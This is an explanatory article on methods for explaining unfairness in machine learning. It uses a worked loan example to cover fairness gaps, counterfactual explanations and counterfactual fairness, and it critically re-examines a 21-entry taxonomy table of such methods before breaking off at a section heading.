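# A taxonomy of methods for explaining unfairness in machine learning

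## Unfair models and what it means to explain them

Machine learning models now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. They learn their rules from records of past cases, and those rules can favour one group over another even if nobody intended it. Research on algorithmic fairness measures differences in how models treat people and looks for ways to reduce them. Research on explainable AI tries to make the decisions of complicated models understandable to the people who build, inspect or are affected by them. Explaining unfairness belongs to both fields, since it means working out why a model treats groups differently. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods for doing this and sorts 21 entries into one table.

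A protected group consists of people who share a value of some attribute, such as gender or race, that should not disadvantage them. Everyone else forms the comparison group. Lawmakers and others have to decide beforehand which attributes deserve protection, because mathematics cannot determine that.

### Two gaps in a small loan book

A hypothetical lender approves a loan when an applicant's income minus debt, in thousands, is at least 20. Ten people from each group apply. A refused applicant's shortfall is the amount by which their income minus debt falls below 20. Some of the refused applicants would have repaid.

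| | Protected group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Approved | 4 | 6 |
| Shortfalls of the refused | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Truly creditworthy | 5 | 5 |
| Shortfalls of the creditworthy but refused | 2, 4 | 1 |

The parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval and $A$ for the group:

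$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{comparison}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{protected}) = \tfrac{6}{10} - \tfrac{4}{10} = 0.2$$

The equal-opportunity gap is the same difference among people who truly merit a favourable decision ($Y=1$). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the idea with loans in mind: people who would pay a loan back should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Three of the five creditworthy applicants in the protected group got a loan, against four of five in the comparison group:

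$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{comparison}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{protected}) = \tfrac{4}{5} - \tfrac{3}{5} = 0.2$$

The example was built so that the two figures agree, but they can easily differ. Suppose the lender also approves the protected applicants with shortfalls of 10 and 12. Both groups now have six approvals and the parity gap is zero, but neither of the new borrowers is creditworthy, so the equal-opportunity gap stays at 0.2. Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to parity. The first, which this example illustrates, is that a lender can satisfy parity by choosing well in one group and badly in the other. The second is that a lender who makes no mistakes can still violate it. If only three protected applicants were creditworthy, such a lender would approve those three and five people in the other group, leaving a parity gap of 0.2.

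Equal opportunity also has a weakness, because it relies on a trustworthy record of who merits what. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so the record partly reflects policing. Equalising a model's rates against such a record does not correct this distortion. The lending example stipulates which applicants are creditworthy, but real lenders rarely learn whether someone they refused would have repaid.

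Sample size also matters. With five creditworthy applicants per group, reversing a single refusal would erase the equal-opportunity gap. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) criticises the common practice of comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold, because apparent violations in small groups are often noise. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size. The invented lender avoids this problem only because its 20 applicants are everyone it ever judges.

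### What the gaps leave open

Both gaps show that the lender's decisions differ between the groups, but not why. The lending rule uses income and debt but not the applicant's group, so group membership can't be a direct cause. The protected group may earn less, or it may earn the same and owe more. An applicant with a shortfall of 12 might earn 30 and owe 22, or earn 50 and owe 42, and the gaps would be 0.2 in either case.

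Hardt and colleagues proved a stronger version of this point with two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate credit score combines an applicant's financial record with a feature that only marks the group, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the most accurate score is wealth alone, which predicts repayment directly and happens to differ between the groups. Many people would call the first score profiling and the second legitimate, but group, repayment and score have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Any test that uses only those three quantities, including the parity and equal-opportunity gaps, must therefore give the same result for both scores. Adding the features to the data is not enough to distinguish them, because someone still has to specify what the features mean or what causes what.

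Mortgage lending has real cases that resemble the two worlds. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) examined confidential records of American applications and found that automated underwriting systems approve minority applicants less often even though the systems have no access to race. Those applicants tend to have lower credit scores and higher leverage, and observable risk factors account for most of the racial difference in lenders' denials. Risk factors the researchers could not see explain at least part of the remaining difference of one to two percentage points. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang gave large language models real loan applications in which they had altered the race and the credit score. The models recommended more denials for Black applicants than for otherwise identical ones, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study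 finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. A regulator who saw only approval rates could not distinguish these situations, although they would need different remedies. Even when credit scores explain a gap, the gap may still be unfair, because the scores may themselves reflect earlier disadvantage.

The gaps also don't show how to remove the disparity. Suppose the invented lender wants to bring both to zero by approving two more protected applicants. It must choose one of the two creditworthy people it refused and one of the four others it refused, which gives eight possible pairs. One pair has shortfalls of 2 and 12. Approving that pair brings both gaps to zero, but the lender would be accepting someone who fell short by 12 and will not repay while still refusing a creditworthy person who fell short by 4. The lender could also refuse more people in the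 comparison group, lower the threshold, or revisit the data.

Finally, a gap of 0.2 does not help a refused applicant, because it is the same whether they fell short by 2 or by 12. Each applicant needs a statement about their own case.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation supplies such a statement: it is the smallest change to a person's features that would change the model's decision. For a model $f$ and a person with features $x$, it is the difference between $x$ and the nearest point $x'$ on the other side of the decision:

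$$x' = \arg\min_{z} \; \text{distance}(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) \neq f(x)$$

An applicant who earns 40 and owes 22 has a margin of 18 and a shortfall of 2. One counterfactual explanation is "With an income of 42, you would have received the loan." Paying off 2 of the debt would also secure the loan, as would raising income by 1 and cutting debt by 1. If distance means the total amount changed, all three changes have a distance of 2, and in general the distance equals the shortfall. Under ordinary straight-line distance, the mixed change is the closest, at about 1.4. The closest counterfactual therefore depends on the distance measure, which the model does not determine.

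Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions. They found the nearest point by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f$ now gives a numerical score, $y'$ is the score the person would need and $d$ is the distance. The first term penalises points that miss the target score and the second penalises points far from the person's actual situation. In practice one solves for $x'$, raises the weight $\lambda$, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. The model itself stays fixed throughout.

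These explanations appeal to lay readers because they can use the result without understanding the model's inner workings. But each explanation is deliberately narrow. It may identify a change the person cannot make and omit one they can, so Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several. The definition also holds all other features constant and requires no knowledge of causes, so it describes how the model would respond to different inputs, without guaranteeing that anyone can bring those inputs about. Research on recourse starts from that difference and studies the actions by which a refused person can obtain a favourable decision. Other researchers average the distances over a group and call the result its burden.

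### Counterfactual fairness is something else

The similar name of counterfactual fairness causes a good deal of confusion. It is a standard for judging a model, and it grew out of an older standard for individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined individual fairness as treating similar people similarly. Their condition is

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \leq d(x, y)$$

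where $d$ measures how different two people are for the task at hand, $M(x)$ gives the probabilities of each outcome for person $x$, and $D$ measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The condition does not mention groups at all. It also rules out most hard thresholds. An applicant with a margin of 20 is certain of a loan and one with a margin of 19 is certain of a refusal, so their treatment differs as much as it can; if $d$ counts the two as nearly alike, the lender has violated individual fairness, even when both applicants belong to the same group. Everything turns on $d$, and Dwork and colleagues conceded that justifying a measure of similarity is among the hardest parts of their approach.

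Kusner and colleagues compared a person with an imagined version of that person rather than with someone else. A model is counterfactually fair if it would have made each possible decision about an individual with the same probability had that individual belonged to a different group. Checking this requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable is produced by others. One uses the person's actual data to infer the background factors that the equations leave open, then changes the person's group and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the decision.

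Whether the lender's rule is unfair to the protected applicant who earns 40 and owes 22 depends on the causal model. If membership of the protected group lowered their pay by 3, the same applicant outside the group would earn 43, have a margin of 21 and get the loan, so the rule is unfair to them. If the group has no influence on income or debt, the margin would still be 18 and the loan would still be refused, so the rule is fair to them. The rule, the records and the counterfactual explanation (2 more in income or 2 less in debt) are the same in both cases. A counterfactual explanation identifies changes in features that would produce a different decision, while counterfactual fairness tests whether a change of group would change the decision.

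Removing the protected attribute from a model does not guarantee this sort of fairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges members of that race, even if it doesn't record race. Counterfactual explanations can miss this problem. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that if the smallest change that reverses a decision includes a change of race, the decision depends on race, but an explanation that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. The invented lender's rule doesn't use group membership, so no counterfactual explanation of it could mention the group.

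### Explaining unfairness and the fairness of explanations

Fragkathoulas and colleagues distinguish three uses of explanations of unfairness: building new measures of unfairness, understanding its causes and designing ways to reduce it. In all three, researchers use the explanation to examine how the model treats people. In a separate literature, researchers study whether explanations themselves serve all groups equally well.

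The invented lender could send every refused applicant a letter stating the shortfall, with exact figures for the comparison group and figures that are 1 too low for the protected group. A protected applicant who is told the shortfall is 1, saves that amount and reapplies would be refused again. The approval rule would be the same and both gaps would still be 0.2, but the explanations would now be unfair as well. Correcting the letters would make the explanations fair without changing the rule.

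Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, explicitly distinguished whether an explanation portrays a model's fairness accurately from whether an explanation method performs equally well for all groups. They tested six methods on three datasets for equal performance, and found that explanation quality was more likely to differ between groups when the model was complex and non-linear. Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, focused on fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches the model it describes. One of their measures is how far fidelity for the worst-served group falls below the average.

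More recently, *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) extended the idea to text. Veldanda asked five language models to justify decisions already fixed in the prompt, including credit decisions, and changed only the person's name. The justifications differed on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level. This result is weaker than it sounds because the main tests used absolute differences, and almost any rewording produces one, even between two names from the same group. When Veldanda tested which group fared worse, only 4 of 25 comparisons were significant, and they showed no uniform pattern. Women received longer explanations than men, while Muslim applicants received fewer distinct reasons than Christian ones.

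The two subjects are harder to separate when explanations describe how a model weighs its inputs. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but according to the explanations, the model penalised one more heavily for debt and rewarded the other more generously for income. Popoola and Sheppard class this as unfairness of explanations. Experiments in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) suggest that something similar happens in practice. Models trained to have small equal-opportunity gaps still showed substantial differences between groups in the weight that explanations gave to each feature. If those explanations are accurate, the model treats the groups unequally, and the case belongs with explaining unfairness. If they are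 inaccurate, the explanation method may be at fault, and retraining the model would be the wrong fix.

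## The classification and the 21 entries it sorts

Fragkathoulas and colleagues built their table from two taxonomies, one of explanation methods and one of approaches to fairness. The explanation taxonomy first divides methods by timing. Intrinsic methods are models whose workings serve as the explanation, data-based methods look for patterns in the data before training, and post-hoc methods explain a model already trained. It further divides post-hoc methods by the access they need, the models they work on, how many decisions an explanation covers, how many explanations they give and what form those take. The fairness taxonomy separates individual from group fairness and criteria that need only observed data from criteria that need causal knowledge. It also groups remedies by whether they act before, during or after training, and classifies approaches by task and kind of data.

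The table has columns for only some of these distinctions. It does not record how many explanations a method gives, whether its fairness criterion is causal, or when a remedy acts. Without a column for the timing of remedies, readers may take the code "Post", which appears under "Stage" in every row, to describe a remedy when it refers to the explanation. Fragkathoulas and colleagues add to the confusion by describing the trend in the table as "post-processing", their own term for remedies that alter a model's outputs. They also added columns for a method's output and its goal.

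Each row is a publication. Some methods the paper discusses have no row, such as counterfactual explanation trees, which use a decision tree to assign actions to many people at once.

### The columns and their codes

These are the ten columns, with a fresh count of the codes.

| Column | What it records | Codes and number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | When the explanation arises | Post-hoc 21 |
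| Access | What the method needs from the model | Black-box 19, gradient 2 |
| Agnostic | Which models the method fits | Model-agnostic 19, model-specific 2 |
| Coverage | Whether an explanation concerns one decision or many | Global 12, local 3, both 6 |
| Explanation type | The form of the explanation | Counterfactual 10, recourse 4, contrastive 2, influence-based 2, Shapley 2, example-based 1 |
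| Output | What the user receives | Free text |
| Level | Whether the unfairness concerns individuals or groups | Group 13, both 8, individual only 0 |
| Fairness type | The standard of fairness | Fairness of recourse 5, exposure 4, base rates 3, base rates and accuracy 3, burden 2, others 4 |
| Task | What the model does | Classification 15, recommendation 5, ranking 1 |
| Goal | The purpose of the explanation | Enhancing fairness metrics 8, understanding causes 19, mitigation 12 |

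With black-box access, a method can only submit inputs and read the model's outputs. Gradient access also lets it compute how the output changes with the inputs or the model's parameters. The taxonomy has a third code, for full access to the internals, but no entry has it. A model-agnostic method works on any type of model and a model-specific one only on certain types. A black-box method can still be model-specific. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) lists two earlier counterfactual methods that need only black-box access but work only for linear models.

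Coverage and level are also easy to confuse. Suppose the invented lender sends each refused applicant a letter stating their shortfall. Each letter is a local explanation because it concerns one decision. An auditor who compares the letters sent to the two groups is using these local explanations to study group-level unfairness. One entry, PreCoF, is coded as local in coverage and group in level.

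One explanation type, the contrastive explanation, compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Influence-based methods trace a model's behaviour to its training data. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total among contributors by averaging what each one adds to every combination of the others. Here the contributors are usually features and the total is the parity gap.

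Among the fairness types, "base rates" corresponds to the parity gap, and "accuracy" corresponds to differences in error rates, such as the equal-opportunity gap. Exposure is the expected attention an item receives because of its position in a ranking or a list of recommendations. Fairness of recourse concerns how hard it is for different people or groups to reverse a refusal.

### The methods behind the numbers

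The published table identifies its rows only by reference number. Below, each method appears under its own name if it has one, and otherwise under a short description.

Five of the ten counterfactual entries explain models that classify people. CERTIFAI finds counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm. It generates random points that receive a different decision, keeps those nearest the person, alters and recombines them, and repeats. A group's burden is the average distance between its members and their counterfactuals. Accuracy-weighted burden combines this distance with the rate at which the model wrongly refuses people. PreCoF compares how often each feature changes in the two groups' counterfactuals. GLOBE-CE looks for a single direction of change that would help a whole group, and FACTS for subgroups tests the same actions on both groups.

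Another entry finds the links that account for bias in a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from objects and the links between them. The remaining four explain recommender systems. The RecWalk entry removes links from a network of users and items and measures how estimated ratings change. GNNUERS alters records of users' interactions with items. CFairER searches for a minimal set of attributes that can make recommendations fairer, while CEF searches for a minimal change to the input features.

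Four entries have the type "recourse". AReS, which Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) introduced in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, produces a summary for decision-makers. It uses two levels of rules, where the outer rule describes a subgroup and the inner rules state what its members should change. Equalizing recourse trains a classifier so that the groups' average distances from its decision boundary are similar. Fair causal recourse compares the effort a person would need to get a favourable decision with the effort they would have needed in the other group. The fourth entry, causal path decomposition, doesn't give anyone a list of actions.

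*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) uses LEWIS, a contrastive method, to estimate the probability that a decision would have been different if some attribute had been different. For example, one rejected loan applicant would have had an estimated 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture.

Gopher, introduced in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), searches for groups of training records whose removal would reduce unfairness the most. It describes each group by its shared characteristics, for example as unmarried women who own houses. The GNN training-node method estimates how much each training node influences a graph neural network's bias. Two entries use Shapley values. One divides a parity gap among features, and the other, Dexer,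 identifies the attributes that most affect a group's place in a ranking.

The last entry re-ranks explained recommendations. Each explanation is a path through a knowledge graph, a network of facts about users and products, and the re-ranking makes the explanations satisfy fairness constraints. Fragkathoulas and colleagues also cite this work as an example of making explanations themselves fair.

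### Two methods called FACTS

Fragkathoulas and colleagues use the name FACTS for two unrelated methods. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021) formed the acronym from "Fairness-Aware Causal paTh decompoSition" in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*. Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) took it from the title of their paper, *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*. From here on, the 2021 method is "causal path decomposition" and the 2023 method is "FACTS for subgroups".

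They would produce quite different explanations for the invented lender. FACTS for subgroups could test the action of raising income by 5, which would get a loan for all four refused applicants in the comparison group but for only two of the six in the protected group. Causal path decomposition would start from a graph of causes in which group membership affects income and debt, which in turn affect the decision. It would then use Shapley values to divide the parity gap of 0.2 between the path through income and the path through debt.

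The rows for FACTS for subgroups and causal path decomposition have the same codes for stage, access, agnosticism, coverage, level and task. They differ in explanation type, but those two codes seem to be swapped. FACTS for subgroups is about people's chances of recourse and has the type "counterfactual", while causal path decomposition attributes a gap to its sources and has the type "recourse". The "counterfactual" code is defensible, since Kavouras and colleagues treat an action that reverses a decision as a counterfactual explanation, but the "recourse" code is hard to justify.

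### The table with names

All rows describe post-hoc methods. B stands for black-box access and G for gradient access, while A means model-agnostic and S means model-specific. Clf stands for classification and Recs for recommendation. The goals are enhancing fairness metrics (E), understanding the causes of unfairness (U) and mitigation (M).

| Method | Access, models | Coverage | Explanation type: output | Level | Fairness type | Task | Goals |
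|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEWIS | B, A | Both | Contrastive: probabilistic counterfactuals, recourses | Both | Fairness of recourse | Clf | U |
| Gopher (research paper) | G, S | Global | Influence-based: patterns in training data | Group | Base rates, accuracy | Clf | U, M |
| PreCoF | B, A | Local | Counterfactual: most significant feature change | Group | Implicit or explicit bias | Clf | U |
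| CERTIFAI | B, A | Local | Counterfactual: counterfactuals | Both | Burden | Clf | E, U |
| Accuracy-weighted burden | B, A | Global | Counterfactual: burden | Both | Burden | Clf | E, U |
| AReS | B, A | Both | Recourse: two-level recourse sets | Both | User study | Clf | U |
| GLOBE-CE | B, A | Global | Counterfactual: counterfactuals | Group | Fairness of recourse | Clf | U |
| FACTS for subgroups | B, A | Global | Counterfactual: counterfactuals | Group | Fairness of recourse | Clf | E, U |
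| Causal path decomposition | B, A | Global | Recourse: causal paths | Group | Base rates | Clf | U, M |
| Equalizing recourse | B, A | Global | Recourse: recourses | Group | Fairness of recourse | Clf | E, M |
| Fair causal recourse | B, A | Both | Recourse: recourses | Both | Fairness of recourse | Clf | E, M |
| GNN edge sets | B, A | Local | Counterfactual: sets of links | Both | Distance-based, base rates, accuracy | Clf | E, U, M |
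| Shapley values for parity | B, A | Both | Shapley: visualisation | Group | Base rates | Clf | U, M |
| RecWalk counterfactuals | B, A | Both | Counterfactual: counterfactuals | Both | Base rates | Recs | U |
| CFairER | B, A | Global | Counterfactual: counterfactuals | Group | Exposure | Recs | U, M |
| CEF | B, A | Global | Counterfactual: counterfactuals | Group | Exposure | Recs | U, M |
| Dexer | B, A | Global | Shapley: distribution of attributes | Group | Exposure | Ranking | U |
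| GNN training nodes | G, S | Global | Influence-based: influence of each node | Group | Base rates, accuracy | Clf | E, U, M |
| Gopher (demonstration) | B, A | Global | Contrastive: subsets of training data | Group | Base rates, accuracy | Clf | U, M |
| GNNUERS | B, A | Global | Counterfactual: counterfactual | Group | Exposure | Recs | U, M |
| Knowledge-graph re-ranking | B, A | Both | Example-based: paths | Both | Constraints | Recs | E, U, M |

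The 21 entries describe 20 methods, because Gopher appears twice. *Generating Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging using Gopher* (Zhu, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the same system and refers readers to the research paper for its algorithms, yet the two rows differ in access, agnosticism and explanation type. Without the demonstration, 18 of the 20 methods are black-box and 2 are gradient methods. Of the same 20, 11 have global coverage and 12 are at the group level.

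Several columns do little to distinguish the methods. Stage is the same for all 21 entries, and access always matches agnosticism, since all 19 black-box entries are model-agnostic and both gradient entries are model-specific. Coverage and level are less closely tied, but 11 entries are global and group-level, and another 5 are marked "both" in each column. The methods differ mostly in explanation type, fairness type, task and goal.

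The explanation types overlap because the table has a code for example-based explanations as well as codes for counterfactual, recourse, contrastive and influence-based explanations, which the taxonomy treats as kinds of example-based explanation. Grouped by family, 19 entries are example-based and 2, the Shapley entries, are feature-based. Causal path decomposition would fit better with the Shapley entries, which would make the split 18 to 3.

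Some cells don't match their column or the surrounding text. AReS has "user study" as its fairness type, but a user study is a way of testing a method. Rawal and Lakkaraju ran one to see whether people could detect discrimination from AReS's summaries. Fragkathoulas and colleagues praise GLOBE-CE for bridging individual and group fairness but code it only as "group".

The missing causal column matters most to someone choosing a method, because two methods with the same access code can need different causal knowledge. CERTIFAI and LEWIS are both coded as black-box, but CERTIFAI needs only a model to query and a person's data, while LEWIS also needs background knowledge of what causes what. Causal path decomposition needs a causal graph, either from experts or estimated from data.

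### Coding one method

Fragkathoulas and colleagues don't justify individual codes in their paper, published in the workshop proceedings of a 2024 database conference, so a reader who wants to check a row has to consult the method's own publication. FACTS, a method for subgroups, is a good one to check because Kavouras and colleagues set out each step.

They start with people whom a model has refused and find combinations of characteristics that are common in both groups. Each combination defines a subgroup. They then collect combinations that are common among approved people and treat these as possible actions. For each subgroup $G$ and action $a$, they change the members' records accordingly, submit the changed records to the model $h$, and calculate the share that now receives a favourable decision:

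$$\text{eff}(a,G) = \frac{|\{x \in G : h(a(x)) = 1\}|}{|G|}$$

They compare this share for the two groups within each subgroup, and rank the subgroups by how far the groups differ.

The main test used a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Among married people in full-time clerical jobs, working overtime in a managerial job would have changed the prediction for 72% of the men. No action reached the chosen threshold of 70% for the women, so the unfairness score was infinite. The score would still have been infinite if an action had worked for 69% of the women, so it makes the finding sound more dramatic than it is.

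**Stage, access and agnosticism.** The audit begins with a trained model, so it is post-hoc. The formula uses the model only to obtain decisions, so access is black-box. The test model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, but no step depends on that, so the method is model-agnostic.

Coverage is coded as "global" because each result concerns many decisions. The code fits loosely, because the clerical subgroup contained less than 2% of the refused men and less than 2% of the refused women.

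**Explanation type and output.** An action that reverses a decision is a counterfactual explanation, and the user receives a list of such actions for each group.

**Level and fairness type.** The level is "group" because the method compares men with women, and the fairness type is "fairness of recourse" because it compares their chances of reversing a refusal. This fairness type covers several definitions that can give conflicting results. For example, a subgroup of unmarried white people aged 42 to 50 ranked as the most unfair when an action had to work for 70% of a group, but counted as fair when 30% was enough.

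**Task.** The model sorts people into two classes, which is classification.

**Goals.** Kavouras and colleagues proposed new definitions of fairness, which justifies the E. The U is harder to justify, because the results show where men and women have different options, and for which actions, but not why the model treats them differently. There is no M because the method doesn't change the model. A coder could still argue for one, because Fragkathoulas and colleagues define mitigation to include recommending specific actions, and Kavouras and colleagues suggest that an organisation could use the results to choose a measure that helps a disadvantaged subgroup.

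Most of these codes follow directly from the procedure. The codes for coverage and goals depend on how broadly one reads the definitions, so differences between entries in those two columns deserve less weight.

### From the published goals to diagnosis, recourse and mitigation

Six entries have one goal, twelve have two and three have all three. These goals describe what a researcher wants, but a refused applicant wants a favourable decision. The following sections therefore sort methods by three purposes: diagnosis finds the sources of unfairness, recourse helps refused applicants obtain a favourable decision, and mitigation reduces unfairness by changing the data, the model or its outputs.

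The published goals of understanding causes and mitigation correspond to diagnosis and mitigation, with some exceptions. Enhancing fairness metrics has no single counterpart. Five of its eight entries (CERTIFAI, accuracy-weighted burden, FACTS for subgroups, equalizing recourse and fair causal recourse) belong with recourse because they measure how far people are from a favourable decision or how hard it would be for them to get one. The other three are the two methods for graph neural networks and the knowledge-graph re-ranking. Measuring bias in a model's outputs is a first step in diagnosis, although it does not identify a source.

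Recourse is missing from the goal column, which is odd because Fragkathoulas and colleagues, following Galhotra and colleagues, name it in their introduction as one of the things an explanation should provide. In the table it appears as an explanation type in four rows and within a fairness type in five. Two rows have both, so seven entries mention recourse in at least one of these columns, or six without causal path decomposition. *Fairness and Explainability in AI* (Pitoura, Tsaparas and colleagues, 2024), the slides for a summer-school course co-taught by Pitoura, one of the table's creators, also keeps the three published goals and lists actionable recourse among the techniques, next to counterfactuals and Shapley values.

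As a result, readers who rely on the goal column will miss some of the methods that would help a refused applicant most directly. LEWIS recommends actions to individuals, and AReS can do so through its rules, but U is the only goal listed for either. Fragkathoulas and colleagues associate such recommendations with mitigation in their text, and on that reading both entries should also have an M.

Recourse should be kept separate from mitigation because it can improve fairness measures through the applicant's effort alone, with no change by the lender. Suppose the protected applicant with a shortfall of 2 pays off 2 of debt, reapplies and gets the loan. The protected group now has five approvals out of ten, so the parity gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The equal-opportunity gap falls to zero because this applicant was one of the two creditworthy people the lender had refused.

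## Explanations before, during and after training

The stage column in the 2024 table has the same entry in every row, but the distinction between stages is still useful. People can look for the source of a disparity in the data before training, in the rules of a model simple enough to read, or in the behaviour of a trained model that nobody can read.

Remedies can also be grouped by stage. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model learns, and post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. An explanation from any stage can lead to a remedy at any other. Suppose the invented lender discovers, before training a model, that its clerks counted overtime as income for the comparison group but not for the protected group. The lender could correct the old records, train a model under a limit on the parity gap, or train as usual and then lower the threshold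 for protected applicants. An explanation can also lead to a remedy at an earlier stage. Gopher, a "Post" entry, examines a trained model but suggests changing the training data, which Pradhan and colleagues describe as pre-processing. Equalizing recourse, another "Post" entry, acts during training.

### Finding discrimination in the data alone

Fragkathoulas and colleagues illustrate the stage before training with general tools such as principal component analysis, which condenses many features into a few. These tools reveal structure in a dataset but don't compare groups. Several methods from 2025 compare groups without needing a model.

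The simplest finds the subgroup whose share differs most between two sets of records. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, define the measure as

$$\text{MSD} = \max_{S} \, |\mu(S) - \nu(S)|$$

where $S$ runs over every subgroup that a combination of protected attributes can describe, such as women over 60, and $\mu(S)$ and $\nu(S)$ are the subgroup's shares of the two sets. Comparing training data with a census shows who is missing from the data. Comparing people with favourable outcomes to people with unfavourable ones shows who is losing out.

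In the invented lender's past decisions, the protected group accounts for 4 of the 10 approvals and 6 of the 10 refusals, a discrepancy of 0.2. That matches the parity gap because the groups are the same size and the lender approves half of all applicants. In general the two figures differ, and they can rank different subgroups highest. Suppose a larger lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants and refuses all 10 members of one subgroup. They make up 2% of the refusals and none of the approvals, a discrepancy of 0.02. A subgroup of 400 people with 180 approvals has a discrepancy of 0.08, although its approval rate of 45% is close to the average. The measure can therefore rank a large subgroup with a mild disadvantage above a small one whose members are all refused.

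The measure does better with combinations of attributes. *humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a software toolkit and tested the toolkit on an invented dataset in which every race and every age group had the same approval rate. The toolkit still identified Blue people aged 0 to 18, with a score of 0.111. If a classifier rejects everyone in this subgroup, as in the accompanying illustration, the score means that they make up a ninth of all rejections.

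Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes, a subgroup's definition can require, exclude or ignore each one, so there are up to $3^d$ subgroups. One census dataset in the tests had more than five billion. Němeček and colleagues avoid listing them by treating the search as a classification problem, in which an optimisation program looks for the single rule that best separates the two sets of records. On ten datasets from the 2018 American census survey, with up to about 380,000 records each, the program almost always found the provably best subgroup within ten minutes.

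They also proved that the number of records needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. If the smaller set has $N$ records, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by no more than

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

This guarantee is fairly loose. For ten attributes and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.14 with 10,000 records and 0.04 with 100,000. In the census tests, the estimates settled quickly as the samples grew, so the bound probably overstates the error.

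A subgroup tells an auditor where a disparity lies but not why. Blau and Fariha (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, try to answer both questions with a system called ExDis. The user supplies a dataset, an outcome, two groups to compare and a causal graph, which is a diagram of the variables that influence one another. Someone must also separate the attributes people cannot change, such as ethnicity, from those they can, such as experience. ExDis uses the fixed attributes to describe a subpopulation and the changeable ones to describe a possible cause. It then estimates how much the cause would change the average outcome in each group, adjusting for variables that influence both the cause and the outcome. The score is

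$$\Delta = \frac{|\text{effect in group 1} - \text{effect in group 2}|}{\text{largest outcome in the data}}$$

In a survey of technology workers, data and business analysts earned $106,000 on average and back-end developers $96,000. Among white respondents aged 25 to 34, six to eight years of professional coding experience raised pay by about $44,000 for analysts and $10,600 for developers. The difference between these two increases gives a score of only about 0.017 because it is divided by the highest pay in the data, $2 million. The same calculation can compare men and women, or any other two groups.

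To find such results, ExDis starts with single fixed attributes, discards any that cover too few people and combines the rest. For each remaining subpopulation, it looks for causes with at most two conditions, then selects a few high-scoring explanations that don't overlap much.

ExDis scores a factor by how unequally it benefits different groups, so it can overlook a common kind of cause, a factor that benefits everyone equally but that one group has more of. Suppose each year of experience adds $2,000 to everyone's pay, and men average five more years than women. Experience then accounts for a $10,000 pay gap, but its score is zero because its effect is the same in both groups.

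Its causal claims also depend on the graph. One of Blau and Fariha's examples, from a medical survey, concerns divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctors had recommended exercise. In this group, not smoking supposedly increases the likelihood of frequent nervousness by 21% in men and reduces it by 14% in everyone else. That may be true, but people also give up smoking because they are ill or worried, and an estimate that ignores this could mistake quitting for a cause of worry when it is an effect.

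Other methods examine one person or a whole population. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez, 2025) starts with a single complainant, searches recorded decisions for similar people inside and outside the protected group, and compares the two groups' outcomes. A difference may indicate discrimination against the complainant. This method would be the first entry in the 2024 table to concern individuals alone.

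At the other extreme, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) divides a population-wide gap into causal parts. In the Adult dataset of American census records from 1994, women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. The analysis attributes about 16 of those points to a direct effect of gender, which doesn't pass through the other variables in its causal graph. A direct effect may reflect discrimination, flaws in the data, or both. Pradhan and colleagues point out that the Adult records give household income for married people and include more married men than married women, so some of the apparent effect of gender may come from how the census recorded income.

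### Models that people can read

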